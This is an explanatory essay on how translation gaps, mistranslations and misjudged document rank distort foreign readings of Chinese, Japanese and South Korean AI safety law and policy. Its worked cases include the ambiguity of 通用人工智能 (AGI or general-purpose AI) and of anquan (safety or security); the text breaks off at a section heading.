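# How translation gaps distort foreign assessments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean AI safety policy

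## How foreign readers learn what Asian AI policy says

China, Japan and South Korea write their rules on artificial intelligence in their own languages, which most of the foreign officials, researchers and journalists who judge those rules cannot read. They rely on English sources such as translations from university centers, reference versions from government institutes, law firms' client notes, and news stories that quote one of these. A rendering is the English wording a translator chooses for a foreign word or phrase. A translation gap is any difference between what people learn from the original text and what foreign readers learn from the English available to them. It can result from a bad rendering, a document with no English version, or a good translation of a text that matters less than it seems to.

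Most of the policy concerns AI safety, which means preventing AI systems from causing unintended harm, including the harm that could follow if people lost control of them. English distinguishes this from AI security, which means protecting AI systems, data and institutions against attack and misuse, but Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both. Western debates about safety focus on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because many researchers expect the most serious dangers to appear there first. Much of what Asian governments have issued on AI safety is soft law, meaning guidelines and codes that carry no legal penalties but still shape what firms do. Foreign readers who look only for fines will miss this influence, since a company may follow a guideline because the ministry that wrote it also supervises the company's industry.

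### One law, from Seoul to a citation

South Korea's AI statute reached English readers in a fairly ordinary way. The National Assembly passed it on December 26, 2024, the government promulgated it on January 21, 2025, and it took effect on January 22, 2026.

One translation that reporters picked up is CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is a policy research group at Georgetown University and a major publisher of English translations of Asian technology policy. The Korean 기본법 in the law's title literally means "basic act," but the translator wrote "framework act" and explained the choice in a footnote. This wording follows the style guide of the Korea Legislation Research Institute, which produces the country's reference translations. Many English articles call the same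 statute the AI Basic Act, so a newcomer can easily mistake it for two laws.

CSET put a three-sentence summary above the translation. The summary dates the Act's passage to January 2025, when the government promulgated it, rather than to the legislature's vote. The web page then prints Articles 1 and 2 and leaves the rest to a PDF. Someone who reads only the web page sees which sectors count as "high-impact AI" but none of the duties that follow. The list of sectors is also open-ended, since its last item allows a presidential decree to add others.

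CoinGeek's news story *South Korea AI Act comes into force with safety measures* quotes the purpose clause in CSET's English translation and credits CSET. In the act's title, however, it uses "Creation of a Trust Foundation" where CSET has "Establishment of Trust," so one article contains two English versions of a single Korean phrase.

The Act was then summarized in the databases that people cite. In July 2026 an analyst for the OECD (2026), the intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, wrote that it sets obligations for "high-risk and generative AI." Both CSET and the Korean institute translate the statute's own category as "high-impact AI." "High-risk" is the term used in the European Union's AI Act, and it brings that law's duties to mind. Someone who relies on the OECD's entry will report in good faith that South Korea regulates high-risk AI, and readers will assume that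 the duties are like the European ones. No one made a serious mistake in this process, and most of the loss of meaning came from condensing and copying after the translators had finished.

Chinese documents also lose material before they reach foreign readers. In July 2023 seven Chinese agencies issued binding rules on generative AI, which produces text and images on request. AGORA, a database of AI laws that belongs to CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, lists them as *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Its editors label the entry an unofficial copy of an unofficial translation and warn that footnotes and translators' notes may be missing. Such omissions matter because translators use notes to admit doubt. When CSET published a Chinese scholars' proposal for an AI law in 2024, the translator added one note on the double meaning of anquan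 and another on the two possible readings of the Chinese term for general AI. Both notes are in the PDF, but the web page that introduces it, CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, prints three of the proposal's articles without the notes.

Library catalogs can also blur the difference between a translation and the original text. The Australian National University's catalog lists China Law Translate's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) under the subject "Regulatory Instrument" and names the translators as the author.

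### Who translates, and who pays

CSET has the most funding, or at least the best-documented funding, of the groups that translate Chinese AI policy for a Western public. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) records the founding grant of $55 million over five years, which Open Philanthropy classed under potential risks from advanced AI. CSET (2026) lists Google.org in the top tier of its 2025 donors, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the Hewlett Foundation in the next, and the chipmaker Nvidia much lower down. CSET's *Funding Policy* stresses the center's independence and states that the center bases part of its research agenda on policymakers' questions and the rest on its staff's own judgment. In its first three years, CSET produced 357 translations of Russian and Chinese documents. The agency Etcetera Language Group translated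 the scholars' draft law, and CSET's translation manager, Ben Murphy, who had spent 14 years at the CIA, edited the translation.

This is more likely to affect which documents get translated than how accurately they are translated. A document that bears on American security has a better chance of reaching English than one that does not. None of this is evidence that the translations are slanted, and the center's notes are more candid than most.

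DigiChina, a Stanford University project, has published translations and commentary on Chinese technology policy since 2017. Most of its money has come from the Ford Foundation. An earlier $250,000 came from a fund whose managers complained that international discussion of the subject often went on without primary sources (Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative, *AI Initiative Supporting Project to Translate and Contextualize Chinese AI Policy*). DigiChina now translates less than it did. In *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan*, its editor, Graham Webster, told Hendrix (2025) that the early work was largely raw policy documents and that translation had since become "a little less important" relative to longer reports.

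DigiChina also hosts other people's work. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organization that works on AI safety, arranged the English version of a model AI law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) includes a warning that DigiChina's editors had not checked it for accuracy. Few people do this work, and Murphy, CSET's translation manager, contributed to that version too.

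China Law Translate relies on volunteers. Its founder, Jeremy Daum, is a senior fellow at Yale Law School's China center (The Wire China, *Jeremy Daum on How Beijing is Controlling China's AI Industry*, 2025). The site favors public law, and some of its busiest pages have been drafts that nobody else was likely to translate. In an interview for China Law & Policy's *Do We Still Need to Translate China's Laws?* (2015), Daum said he didn't guarantee accuracy. His safeguard was that any reader could correct a translation, though at the time only about one visitor in a hundred had ever opened the editing panel. Commercial services lean toward business law and charge for access. Mok (2023), *Tentative Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, covers China's 2023 generative AI rules but requires a subscription, and a search for "Interim Measures", another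 English title for the rules, may miss it.

### What an English version is worth in law

Korea and Japan run public translation programs, but the translations have no legal force. The Korea Legislation Research Institute describes its versions as "neither official nor legally effective." The institute says it translates laws to attract investment and trade and to raise the country's standing. The laws cover a wide range of subjects, and in mid-October 2026 it posted the Aviation Safety Act, a law to promote Korean cuisine and several decrees about harbors. Each text goes through ten steps, including four rounds of correction, a check by subject experts and another by a native speaker. The institute's *번역공정*, or translation process, gives the usual wait as about six months from the day a law takes effect, and sometimes longer.

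The institute also revises its own wording. Article 36 of the AI statute requires a "domestic agent" in the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2025) translation and a "domestic representative" in the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) translation, which followed amendments to the Act. A reader comparing the two cannot tell from the English headings whether the change came from the legislature or the translators.

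In Japan, the ministry responsible for a law drafts the English translation, and the Ministry of Justice then has a native speaker, a legal expert and a coordinator review it. *About This Site* explains that because this process is slow, the Ministry of Justice releases some drafts early and marks them "tentative." Here "tentative" describes the translation, whereas in Mok's title for the Chinese rules it describes the rules themselves, which still bind companies. The front page of the ministry's database, *Japanese Law Translation*, states that only the Japanese text has legal effect and disclaims responsibility for accuracy, reliability and currency. It also warns that ", etc." in Japanese statutes can widen the scope of a rule or stand for a defined series of terms. An English reader who skips it as filler may therefore misjudge whom the rule covers.

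### Four kinds of gap

The simplest kind of translation gap is a mistranslation. LexisNexis' *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) correctly gives the heading of China's 2023 rules on generative AI as "Order No. 15." Digital Watch Observatory's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* gives it as "make No. 15," because the Chinese character for "order," 令, can also be a verb meaning "make." The same error, probably from automatic translation, appears in a law firm's English printout of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023). The error matters because a lawyer would recognize a binding instrument by the word "order."

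Some words have no single English equivalent. The standard example is the Chinese word anquan, which can mean "safety" or "security". The translator of the scholars' draft chose between the two sentence by sentence, and another translator could have chosen differently without making a mistake.

A text may also be translated into English late or never. The decree that sets out the details of South Korea's AI statute took effect on January 22, 2026, so on the Korean institute's usual timetable an English version would be due around July 22. But MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) reported on July 14 that the government had already approved a revised decree, and attached the ministry's statement in Korean.

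In the remaining kind of distortion, the translation is correct but the reader misjudges the document's rank or force, for example by mistaking a professors' proposal for a government bill.

### The ranks of document

All three countries arrange their rules in layers, and a lower layer cannot contradict a higher one. The table simplifies this hierarchy, particularly for technical standards, whose practical effect depends on whether a regulator tests for compliance with them.

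| | China | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Law of the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Act of the Diet | Act of the National Assembly |
| Decree or ministry rule | State Council regulations; below them departmental rules, often titled "measures" or "provisions" | Cabinet orders; ministerial ordinances | Presidential enforcement decree; ministerial enforcement rules and notifications |
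| Standard | National standards, some mandatory, most recommended | Mostly voluntary | Mostly voluntary |
| Guideline | Frameworks, ethical norms | Ministry guidelines | Ministry guidelines |
| Party text | Readouts and leaders' speeches | No close counterpart | No close counterpart |

English titles are a poor guide to these layers. "Interim Measures" sounds provisional and minor, yet the 2023 Chinese measures are a departmental rule that companies have had to obey since August 15 of that year. They also rest on statutes. In the conversation with Hendrix, Webster named the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information as the base of Chinese AI regulation. "Global AI Governance Action Plan" sounds weightier, but Webster read that 2025 document as committing the Chinese government to nothing specific.

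The scholars' draft of 2024 shows how widely a misjudgment of a document's official rank can spread. Six academics and an engineer from a think tank under the industry ministry wrote it and posted it on a university institute's WeChat account. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) has the full form of a statute, with chapters, numbered articles and liabilities. The English title keeps the words "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars," but above it CSET introduced the text as a preliminary draft of "China's proposed AI Law." AGORA's entry, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), lists the status as "Proposed" and includes a link marked "Official source." In *Scholar-Recommended AI Law Published For Consideration* (2024), the American law firm Akin Gump told clients that the draft was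 out for the public and the legislature to consider.

*China x AI Reference list* (Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek and colleagues, 2025) describes this draft and its rival from the Academy of Social Sciences as unofficial expert proposals, and says the legislature's plan for 2025 showed no intention to draft an AI law. Such drafts can still be useful evidence. DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* points out that scholars' texts sometimes feed directly into an official bill, though sometimes the effort stalls. But a forecaster who counted this draft as a bill would have thought China was much closer to a comprehensive AI law than it was.

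Foreign readers of South Korean policy commonly make the mistake of reading only the statute. A presidential enforcement decree sets the thresholds and details that the statute leaves open, and ministry rules, notifications and guidelines sit below the decree. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion piece for privacy professionals, Min wrote that many readers abroad had expected something like the EU's AI Act, but that the draft decree of September 2025 turned out otherwise. Less of the lower-level material is translated into English. By April 2024 the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2024) had translated 10,877 statutes and 5,752 enforcement decrees, including superseded versions, and 11 enforcement rules. Japan's official database covers laws and regulations, so readers depend on the ministry for any English version of its guidelines.

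Party texts are the hardest to rank. A readout is an official summary of a leadership meeting, which the authorities publish instead of a transcript. It has no legal force, so a lawyer would put it at the bottom of the table, but a political analyst might put it at the top because the officials who write the rules take direction from the party's leaders. Slogans are also hard to rank. Messingschlager, in *Lost in translation*, recalls that Western headlines described Xi Jinping's 2021 "common prosperity" campaign as a Maoist turn, although Chinese officials stressed that it meant neither egalitarianism nor robbing the rich. Messingschlager is arguing for governments to consult more independent scholars, and official reassurance is weak evidence of what a campaign will do. Still, "common prosperity" was an accurate translation, and the dispute was over how much policy the slogan represented.

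## China: does the official term mean AGI or general-purpose AI?

CSET's web page on the scholars' draft law omits some translator's notes, including one on the phrase 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). Some English writers translate it as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Others write "general-purpose AI," which can mean just a chatbot that handles both poetry and tax questions. China's top leaders have used the phrase rarely and briefly, so a foreign reader's view of whether Beijing is pursuing AGI can depend on the translator's choice.

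### Six characters, three renderings

The phrase 通用人工智能 begins with the adjective 通用 (*tongyong*), which describes something that works in many settings, such as a charger that fits any phone. It is also the "General" in the Chinese names of General Motors and General Electric. The rest of the phrase, 人工智能 (*rengong zhineng*), is the ordinary Chinese word for AI, made up of 人工, "artificial," and 智能, "intelligence." A Chinese reader therefore sees "AI" with an adjective in front of it, whereas in "artificial general intelligence" the adjective "general" comes in the middle and describes "intelligence."

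The two terms began as names for the same idea. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese science and technology at CSET, gave the history in an interview with Kuo for *The Diplomat*. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who spent years in China, popularized "AGI" in the early 2000s, and his colleague Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same concept. Goertzel later admitted he preferred Wang's word order, but he kept "AGI" because he feared people would misconstrue "GAI."

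A term's origin doesn't settle what officials mean by it twenty years later. Heide notes in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that translators choose among "artificial general intelligence," "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence," depending on context. English readers associate "AGI" with Silicon Valley's arguments about superhuman machines, and "general-purpose AI" with the European Union's AI Act, which uses the phrase as a legal category for models like those behind ChatGPT. "General artificial intelligence" is the most literal translation and the least familiar, and English writers often go on to shorten it to "AGI."

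### From a research list to the Politburo

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan, best known for the goal of making China the world's main AI innovation center by 2030. The term 通用人工智能 appears in a box of research topics, as part of the phrase 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) translates this phrase as "data-driven common AI data models and theories," which mistakenly turns mathematical models into data models. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson 2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, has "general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory."

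The Chinese allows either reading. The adjective "general" can modify "AI," which makes the topic mathematical models of general AI, or "models," which makes it general models for AI of any sort. The phrase comes last in an entry on big data, after decision-making with incomplete information, which would be an odd place to announce a national goal of building AGI. Another line in the plan sounds much more like such a goal, but a search for the disputed term would miss it because the wording is different. In DigiChina's translation, the drafters want human-machine systems whose "learning and reflection approach or exceed human intelligence levels."

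The Politburo, the Communist Party's 24-member leadership body, used the term in the readout of its April 28, 2023 meeting on the economy. The sentence was 要重视通用人工智能发展,营造创新生态,重视防范风险, meaning that China should take the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* seriously, create an environment for innovation and take care to prevent risks. The preceding sentence was about electric vehicles, charging stations and power grids. Heide identifies the readout as the first from the Politburo to promote the technology.

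*Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance*, by Irene and Westgarth in ChinaTalk, an English newsletter on Chinese technology, translates the term in the readout as "general artificial intelligence." The next paragraph uses "AGI" instead and treats the readout as a statement attributed to Xi himself. Irene and Westgarth also found earlier official uses, including a 2019 opinion piece in the state prosecutors' newspaper on criminal liability for "AGI robots" and an "AGI Innovation Park" that Beijing's city government began funding in 2021. These examples support different readings of the term, because a robot that could stand trial must be something like AGI in the English sense, while the park's name could refer to any product its tenants hope to sell.

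The state press usually explains a phrase like this after it appears in a readout. According to ChinaTalk, a *People's Daily* article did so a couple of months after the meeting. It cited the Politburo and contrasted "specialized" AI with general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do multiple tasks, and it described the technology as being in its "early stages." The *Economic Daily*, also state-run, gave a bolder definition, which Heide translates as "an AI system with universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability." Autonomy and creativity go well beyond doing several tasks, so an official who read both papers could reasonably have been unsure how much the Politburo was asking for.

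### What officials did with it

Beijing's city government responded within weeks. According to Heide, most of its measures on *tongyong rengong zhineng* addressed the practical needs of companies training large language models, which were short of computing power and good data. The city also wanted research into other ways of building general AI systems. Jamestown quotes the phrase 探索通用人工智能新路径, "exploring new paths toward AGI," and explains that these paths were brain-inspired AI and embodied AI, which controls a body such as a robot's. Here the term seems to refer to something that large language models might not reach, which brings its meaning closer to AGI.

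The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology read the instruction more modestly. It made "AGI" a focus area in a funding round that also covered the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. ChinaTalk reports that the projects aimed for data centers with 1,024 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, by 2025. American companies were building clusters of 100,000 GPUs. The ministry probably didn't expect human-level AI from these projects.

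People around the ministry also applied the term to products already on sale. China Electronics News (2024), a trade newspaper, reported that AI had already entered the stage of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, represented by large models. A slide deck from CCID (2025), a research institute under the ministry, describes a *tongyong rengong zhineng* industry and measures its growth by the market for large language models. Translating the term as "AGI" would make either source appear to claim that AGI had already arrived.

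### Five words in a Five-Year Plan

In March 2026 China published its 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets policy for 2026 to 2030. A sentence on algorithms encourages work on several kinds of AI and ends with 探索通用人工智能发展路径. The phrase translates word for word as "explore / general / AI / development / path."

Several English versions of the clause appeared. Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organization, analyzed it in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), published in its newsletter, AI Safety in China. The consultancy Trivium China covered it in *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*. EUCLERA, a technical assistance project on Chinese legal reform, translated the whole plan as *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), two specialists translated it in opposite ways on the same web page.

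| Version | Wording | What the English changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety in China | "exploring pathways towards AGI development" | Makes AGI a destination |
| Trivium China | "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" | Very little |
| EUCLERA | "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" | Adds "actively" and drops "development" |
| Paul Triolo, in DigiChina | "'explore' the development of artificial general intelligence" | Drops the paths |
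| Johanna Costigan, in DigiChina | "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI" | Makes general-purpose AI a destination |

The choice of preposition matters as well as the choice of adjective. The Chinese has no preposition between the technology and the path, but English needs one. "Toward" implies that China hasn't yet achieved the technology, while "for" leaves room for a technology that already exists and needs further development. EUCLERA's version also hides a useful clue by translating the same adjective, 通用, as "general-purpose" in the plan's next sentence, where it describes large models. An English reader can't tell that "general AI" and "general-purpose" models share a word in Chinese.

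The verb "explore" is weak. The drafters also used it elsewhere in the plan for matters they had not settled, such as who should own the rights to AI-generated work, but they wrote "fully implement" for "AI+," the program to spread AI through the economy. AI Safety in China reads the phrase as implying neither a near-term timeline nor confidence in any one route, and adds that the Chinese term need not carry the connotations of the English "AGI." Costigan points out that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, does not mention AGI.

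### How the clause became a declaration

On March 6, Trivium China told subscribers in *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) that the plan was the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. Trivium said this mattered because a race to AGI had become a driving force of technology policy in Washington. In its other article, Trivium also called the plan the first such document but warned about the cautious verb.

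A post on LessWrong, a forum where many readers worry about catastrophic risks from AI, dropped this caution in its headline, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. The post quoted the Chinese from an official website, linked to Trivium's March 6 piece and gave a good translation that used "general artificial intelligence." The headline introduced both "AGI" and "declares," which is much stronger than "explore." The same thing had happened in 2023, when ChinaTalk's translation used "general artificial intelligence" but its headline had Xi talking about AGI. A better translation wouldn't have prevented either headline.

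The poster was puzzled that the drafters had given less than half a sentence of a 140-page document to what the poster considered the most important invention in history, and guessed that they didn't understand what AGI meant. A simpler explanation is that they meant something less significant than AGI. A commenter raised this possibility, arguing that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" was the better translation and that the phrase had been in Chinese plans since 2017. The poster replied that this "certainly changes things."

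The poster later made a stronger argument that doesn't depend on translation. Five-year plans usually feed into the criteria for promoting provincial leaders, so even a vague clause can direct money in a way that a line in the 2017 research list could not. The commenter still thought the phrase ambiguous. Both may be right, since a clause with a vague goal can still lead local officials to spend money on it, as with Beijing's measures after the 2023 readout.

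### The argument that officials mean AGI

Hannas and Chang argue mainly from usage. Their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. They also define AGI loosely, as an agent's ability to learn any intellectual task that a human can, and say Wang coined the Chinese term for this concept. They told Kuo they conclude that "both sides are talking the same endgame."

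This is good evidence that "AGI" is a legitimate translation, and none of the skeptics discussed here cites a body of documents of that size. It is weaker evidence of what the term means in any particular official sentence. Thousands of AI documents will include scientists' papers and company statements as well as government texts, and Hannas and Chang didn't break down the total by author in the interview. A Chinese writer who adds "AGI" in parentheses may just be supplying the usual English abbreviation while describing a chatbot. "Endgame" is also a claim about goals, and two governments can use the same word for a technology but want it to very different degrees.

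Johnson argues from the sequence of policies that the party treats frontier research and everyday deployment as parts of one strategy, and that AGI is central to it. In Johnson's reading, the 2017 plan made "generalizable" intelligence a research goal. Xi urged scientists toward the frontier at a 2018 Politburo study session on AI, and at another in April 2025 he told the Politburo to seize the advantage. Meanwhile, local governments took up *tongyong rengong zhineng* by name. Anhui adopted a three-year action plan for it, Inner Mongolia held a competition that drew more than 120 enterprises, and Shanghai listed its subfields. In 2025, the industry ministry and the State Council wrote general models and AI agents into plans for the whole economy, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035.

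The local record is solid because the documents contain the term, but the national record requires more interpretation. "Generalizable" translates 泛化, a different word from 通用. In machine learning it refers to how well a model handles data it has not seen before, and the 2017 plan uses it in a passage on machine learning theory. Johnson writes that Xi's 2018 speech "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used," and calls the 2025 session a tacit endorsement of AGI. But CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) introduces the official account of that session with a list of Xi's themes that does not include AGI: Chinese superiority in AI, domestic chips and software, AI for science, and risks and laws.

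The 2025 industrial policies raise the same difficulty. The ministry used the phrase 通用大模型, "general large models," and paired it with models for particular industries. Johnson takes this as a sign that AGI had entered industrial policy. But if general models count as AGI, then China's policy refers to AGI throughout, and the models behind ordinary commercial chatbots are AGI too.

### The argument for a broader meaning

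The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate notes that the term is ambiguous, then looks at how the Chinese system interpreted the Politburo's sentence. The *People's Daily* explained the term as AI that can do multiple tasks. The industry ministry applied the term to small projects. Provincial programs, including those the Believer cites as proof of ambition, emphasized healthcare, government services, urban management and self-driving cars. The Skeptic infers that officials took the sentence as an instruction to support large models and their uses. ChinaTalk sided with the Skeptic, at least on government policy, and found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon.

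Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, reached a similar conclusion in June 2025. He argued that there was little evidence of a top-down Chinese effort to build AGI and noted that the term could mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, though he acknowledged that he could not see into China's defense sector. Costigan goes further and holds that the term translates to "general-purpose," describing a tool with many uses rather than a humanlike mind.

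The weak point in this argument is that it tends to treat small budgets as evidence of what the term means. A ministry could mean AGI in the fullest sense but spend little on it because it thinks AGI is decades away. The *Economic Daily*'s definition also fits the modest reading poorly. The 2026 clause is a problem for "general-purpose AI" in particular. Chinese companies already sell general-purpose AI, and the trade press had announced its arrival two years earlier, so it would be odd for the state to spend until 2030 exploring paths toward it. The drafters probably meant something more general than current models, without committing themselves to the human-level systems that Americans call AGI. "General AI," with the Chinese characters beside it, preserves that vagueness better than either popular translation.

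### Companies speak for themselves

Chinese executives are easier to translate, because many of them say "AGI." ChinaTalk quotes Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, saying "Our destination is AGI," and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI calling AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Eddie Wu of Alibaba has described AGI as AI able to perform more than 80 percent of human capabilities. In September 2025, Wu called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, and the Chinese text that Jamestown quotes has "AGI" and "ASI" in Latin letters. Robin Li of Baidu, however, has said that the most powerful AI at the time was far from AGI.

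These statements are evidence about the companies. Johnson cites Wu's remark, alongside a DeepSeek release, to show that "the Party-state now views general intelligence as both attainable and necessary," but Wu runs a listed company that sells cloud services. The remarks may not represent a settled position even within a company. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, which draws on many expert dialogues among Chinese, American and European participants, explains that such remarks often reflect personal views because the companies have no shared definition of AGI. Costigan seems about right that Liang can talk about AGI in public while the government makes clear that pursuing it should not become China's whole approach to AI.

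State-backed laboratories complicate the division. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which has the disputed term in its Chinese name, was founded in 2020 with support from the city and the science ministry. Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, wants to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of a human being. The institute's best-known creation is Tong Tong, a simulated little girl whose name repeats the first character of 通用. According to the institute's brochure, she appeared in the Beijing government's work report for 2024, so at least one official document has featured a project that aims at humanlike intelligence. But Zhu's program has little in common with the American race to train ever larger models. In an interview that Geopolitechs transcribed, he dismissed most people at companies who talk about AGI as entrepreneurs using the term to raise funds.

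### Testing a single sentence

One way to check a reference to "AGI" in an English account of Chinese policy is to look at the word the Chinese author contrasts with 通用. If it is 专用, "specialized," the author probably means general-purpose AI. A contrast between "weak" and "strong" AI, or with human ability, suggests AGI. Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the *People's Daily* in February 2025 that the world was passing from weak AI to strong AI. His statement is better evidence of AGI thinking than most sentences containing the disputed phrase. In the Five-Year Plan, the sentence after the clause containing the phrase pairs general models with industry-specific ones, which favors "general-purpose AI."

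When "AGI" appears in parentheses after the Chinese term, the author had the English term in mind, though they may be using it loosely. The absence of "AGI" usually proves little, but it is mildly informative in the Five-Year Plan. The plan puts "REITs" in parentheses after the Chinese for real estate investment trusts, but doesn't add "AGI" after the Chinese AI term.

Who uses the term matters more than which of the two translations is chosen. The same six characters mean different things coming from a laboratory director with a theory of mind, a founder seeking investors, a city competing for startups, or a national planning document that every ministry must accept. An English article that quotes the term without identifying the source omits the most useful information for interpreting it.

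Finally, the budget can indicate how committed the government is, but not what the term means. The clause in the Five-Year Plan has no money, target or date attached, but the same chapter calls for feasibility studies of ultra-large computing clusters, which an American-style push for AGI would need. In early 2025, ChinaTalk said it would change its verdict if the government or major investors radically centralized resources while changing their tone in public.

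## China: one word for safety and security

The word anquan (安全) appears throughout Chinese policy, from the Cybersecurity Law to the test sheets for chatbots, and each time a translator must choose between "safety" and "security." The choice affects what the Chinese government seems to be worried about. Anquan also covers the security of the state, so the Chinese text often concerns neither accidents nor attackers. An official who uses the word may be thinking of what a chatbot tells people about Taiwan.

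### Harm by a system and harm to it

English-speaking engineers distinguish safety from security. Xingyu Zhao's *Not All anquan Is the Same* (2026), an essay from Wuhan University, borrows a rule of thumb from the engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Safety concerns the harm a system does to its environment, and security concerns the harm the environment does to the system. A car has a safety problem if its perception software endangers people because it doesn't see well enough, even with no fault and no attacker. It has a security problem if someone breaks into that software remotely.

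Safety and security are separate professions. Safety engineers look for hazards and try to reduce risk, the combined likelihood and severity of harm, to a tolerable level. Security engineers start by asking what they need to protect from an adversary who adapts.

Zhao writes that Chinese researchers know the difference between safety and security but have no short way to express it in a title, a keyword or a form. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to stress national security and criminal misuse. The change is clear in English, but the usual Chinese translation is the same for both names.

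Zhao's vehicle-software example shows how this ambiguity could do damage. A developer argues that a self-driving car is safe because it has a countermeasure for every hazardous situation the developer has identified. But an attacker could bypass the signature check on over-the-air updates and install software that changes a threshold in the car's perception system. This is a security threat, and it also defeats the safety argument. If the review papers use anquan for both problems, reviewers may ask only whether the list of hazards is complete, and never ask for an analysis of possible attackers, evidence that the signature check works, or controls on software suppliers. The case is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

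Zhao wants Chinese engineers to keep *anquan* for safety and to use 安保 (*anbao*) for security. Chinese diplomats already use *anbao* for arrangements that protect people and companies abroad. Zhao prefers it to 安防 (*anfang*), which makes people think of surveillance cameras and door locks.

Zhao also answers three objections. The strongest, in Zhao's view, is that laws, standards and textbooks have already fixed the existing terms. Zhao would leave official names alone and start with new papers and glossaries, where a writer can put the proposed term beside the official one. Zhao also argues against waiting, because the ambiguity spreads into checklists and databases, where no one can fix it by explaining the context. The second objection is that *anbao* doesn't sound like a computing term, and Zhao replies that "firewall" and "sandbox" didn't either. The third is that safety and security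 are intertwined in modern machines. Zhao agrees, but notes that doctors need separate words for causes, symptoms and treatments even though these are intertwined too.

These answers are good for engineers but offer little to foreign readers of Chinese policy, who mostly read laws and standards, because Zhao would leave the names of those texts unchanged. The rule of thumb also works badly for speech. If a chatbot produces a call to overthrow the government, the rule would class this as a safety problem, because the system is harming its surroundings. But Zhao's description of *anbao* includes protecting "social order," which would make it a security problem.

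### Two English titles for one standard

China's main standard for chatbots and other generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, is a good test of the word. It took effect on November 1, 2025. TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, oversaw the drafting. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the police ministry took part.

The English translation is CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The Chinese drafters supplied their own English title, "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service." CSET prints both titles and explains in a note that it mostly uses "safety" because the drafters are mainly discussing accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage. The full Chinese title contains anquan twice, and CSET translates it first as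 part of "Cybersecurity Technology" and then as "Safety."

CSET's reason is debatable, partly because CSET has described the same project differently. The web page for CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, a translation of the 2024 draft, carries the same note about accidents. But the summary at the top of the page describes the draft as primarily a way to stop AI from generating content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, which a reader couldn't tell from the English title alone. Both descriptions can be true if a forbidden answer counts as an accident, as it probably does for a company facing the regulator.

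Choosing between "safety" and "security" case by case also makes it hard to stay consistent. One clause of the standard requires companies to separate the computers that train a model from those that serve the public. CSET translates its heading as "Model Environment Security" in the main text and "Model Environment Safety" in the appendix on testing. An English reader could also mistake a companion standard on training data for two standards. The 2026 translation refers to it by a title that includes "Security Specifications", but CSET's earlier translation of the draft was titled *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*.

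A translator can avoid this by using one word throughout. A Chinese engineering journal did so in the English version of a paper on AGI, using "security" for every anquan. The translator explained in a note that deciding case by case would have been too subjective. But this choice is also misleading, because the paper addresses whether a machine that surpasses people would go on obeying them, which is the central question of AI safety in the West. Someone searching for "AI safety" would probably miss the paper.

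Others accept the problem. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese institutions that do work similar to that of the American and British AI safety institutes, writes "safety/security" when it translates the titles of its sources. The newsletter AI Safety in China, despite its name, calls the generative AI rules "security" standards, as does SESEC, a European standards office.

### Thirty-one risks and a pass mark

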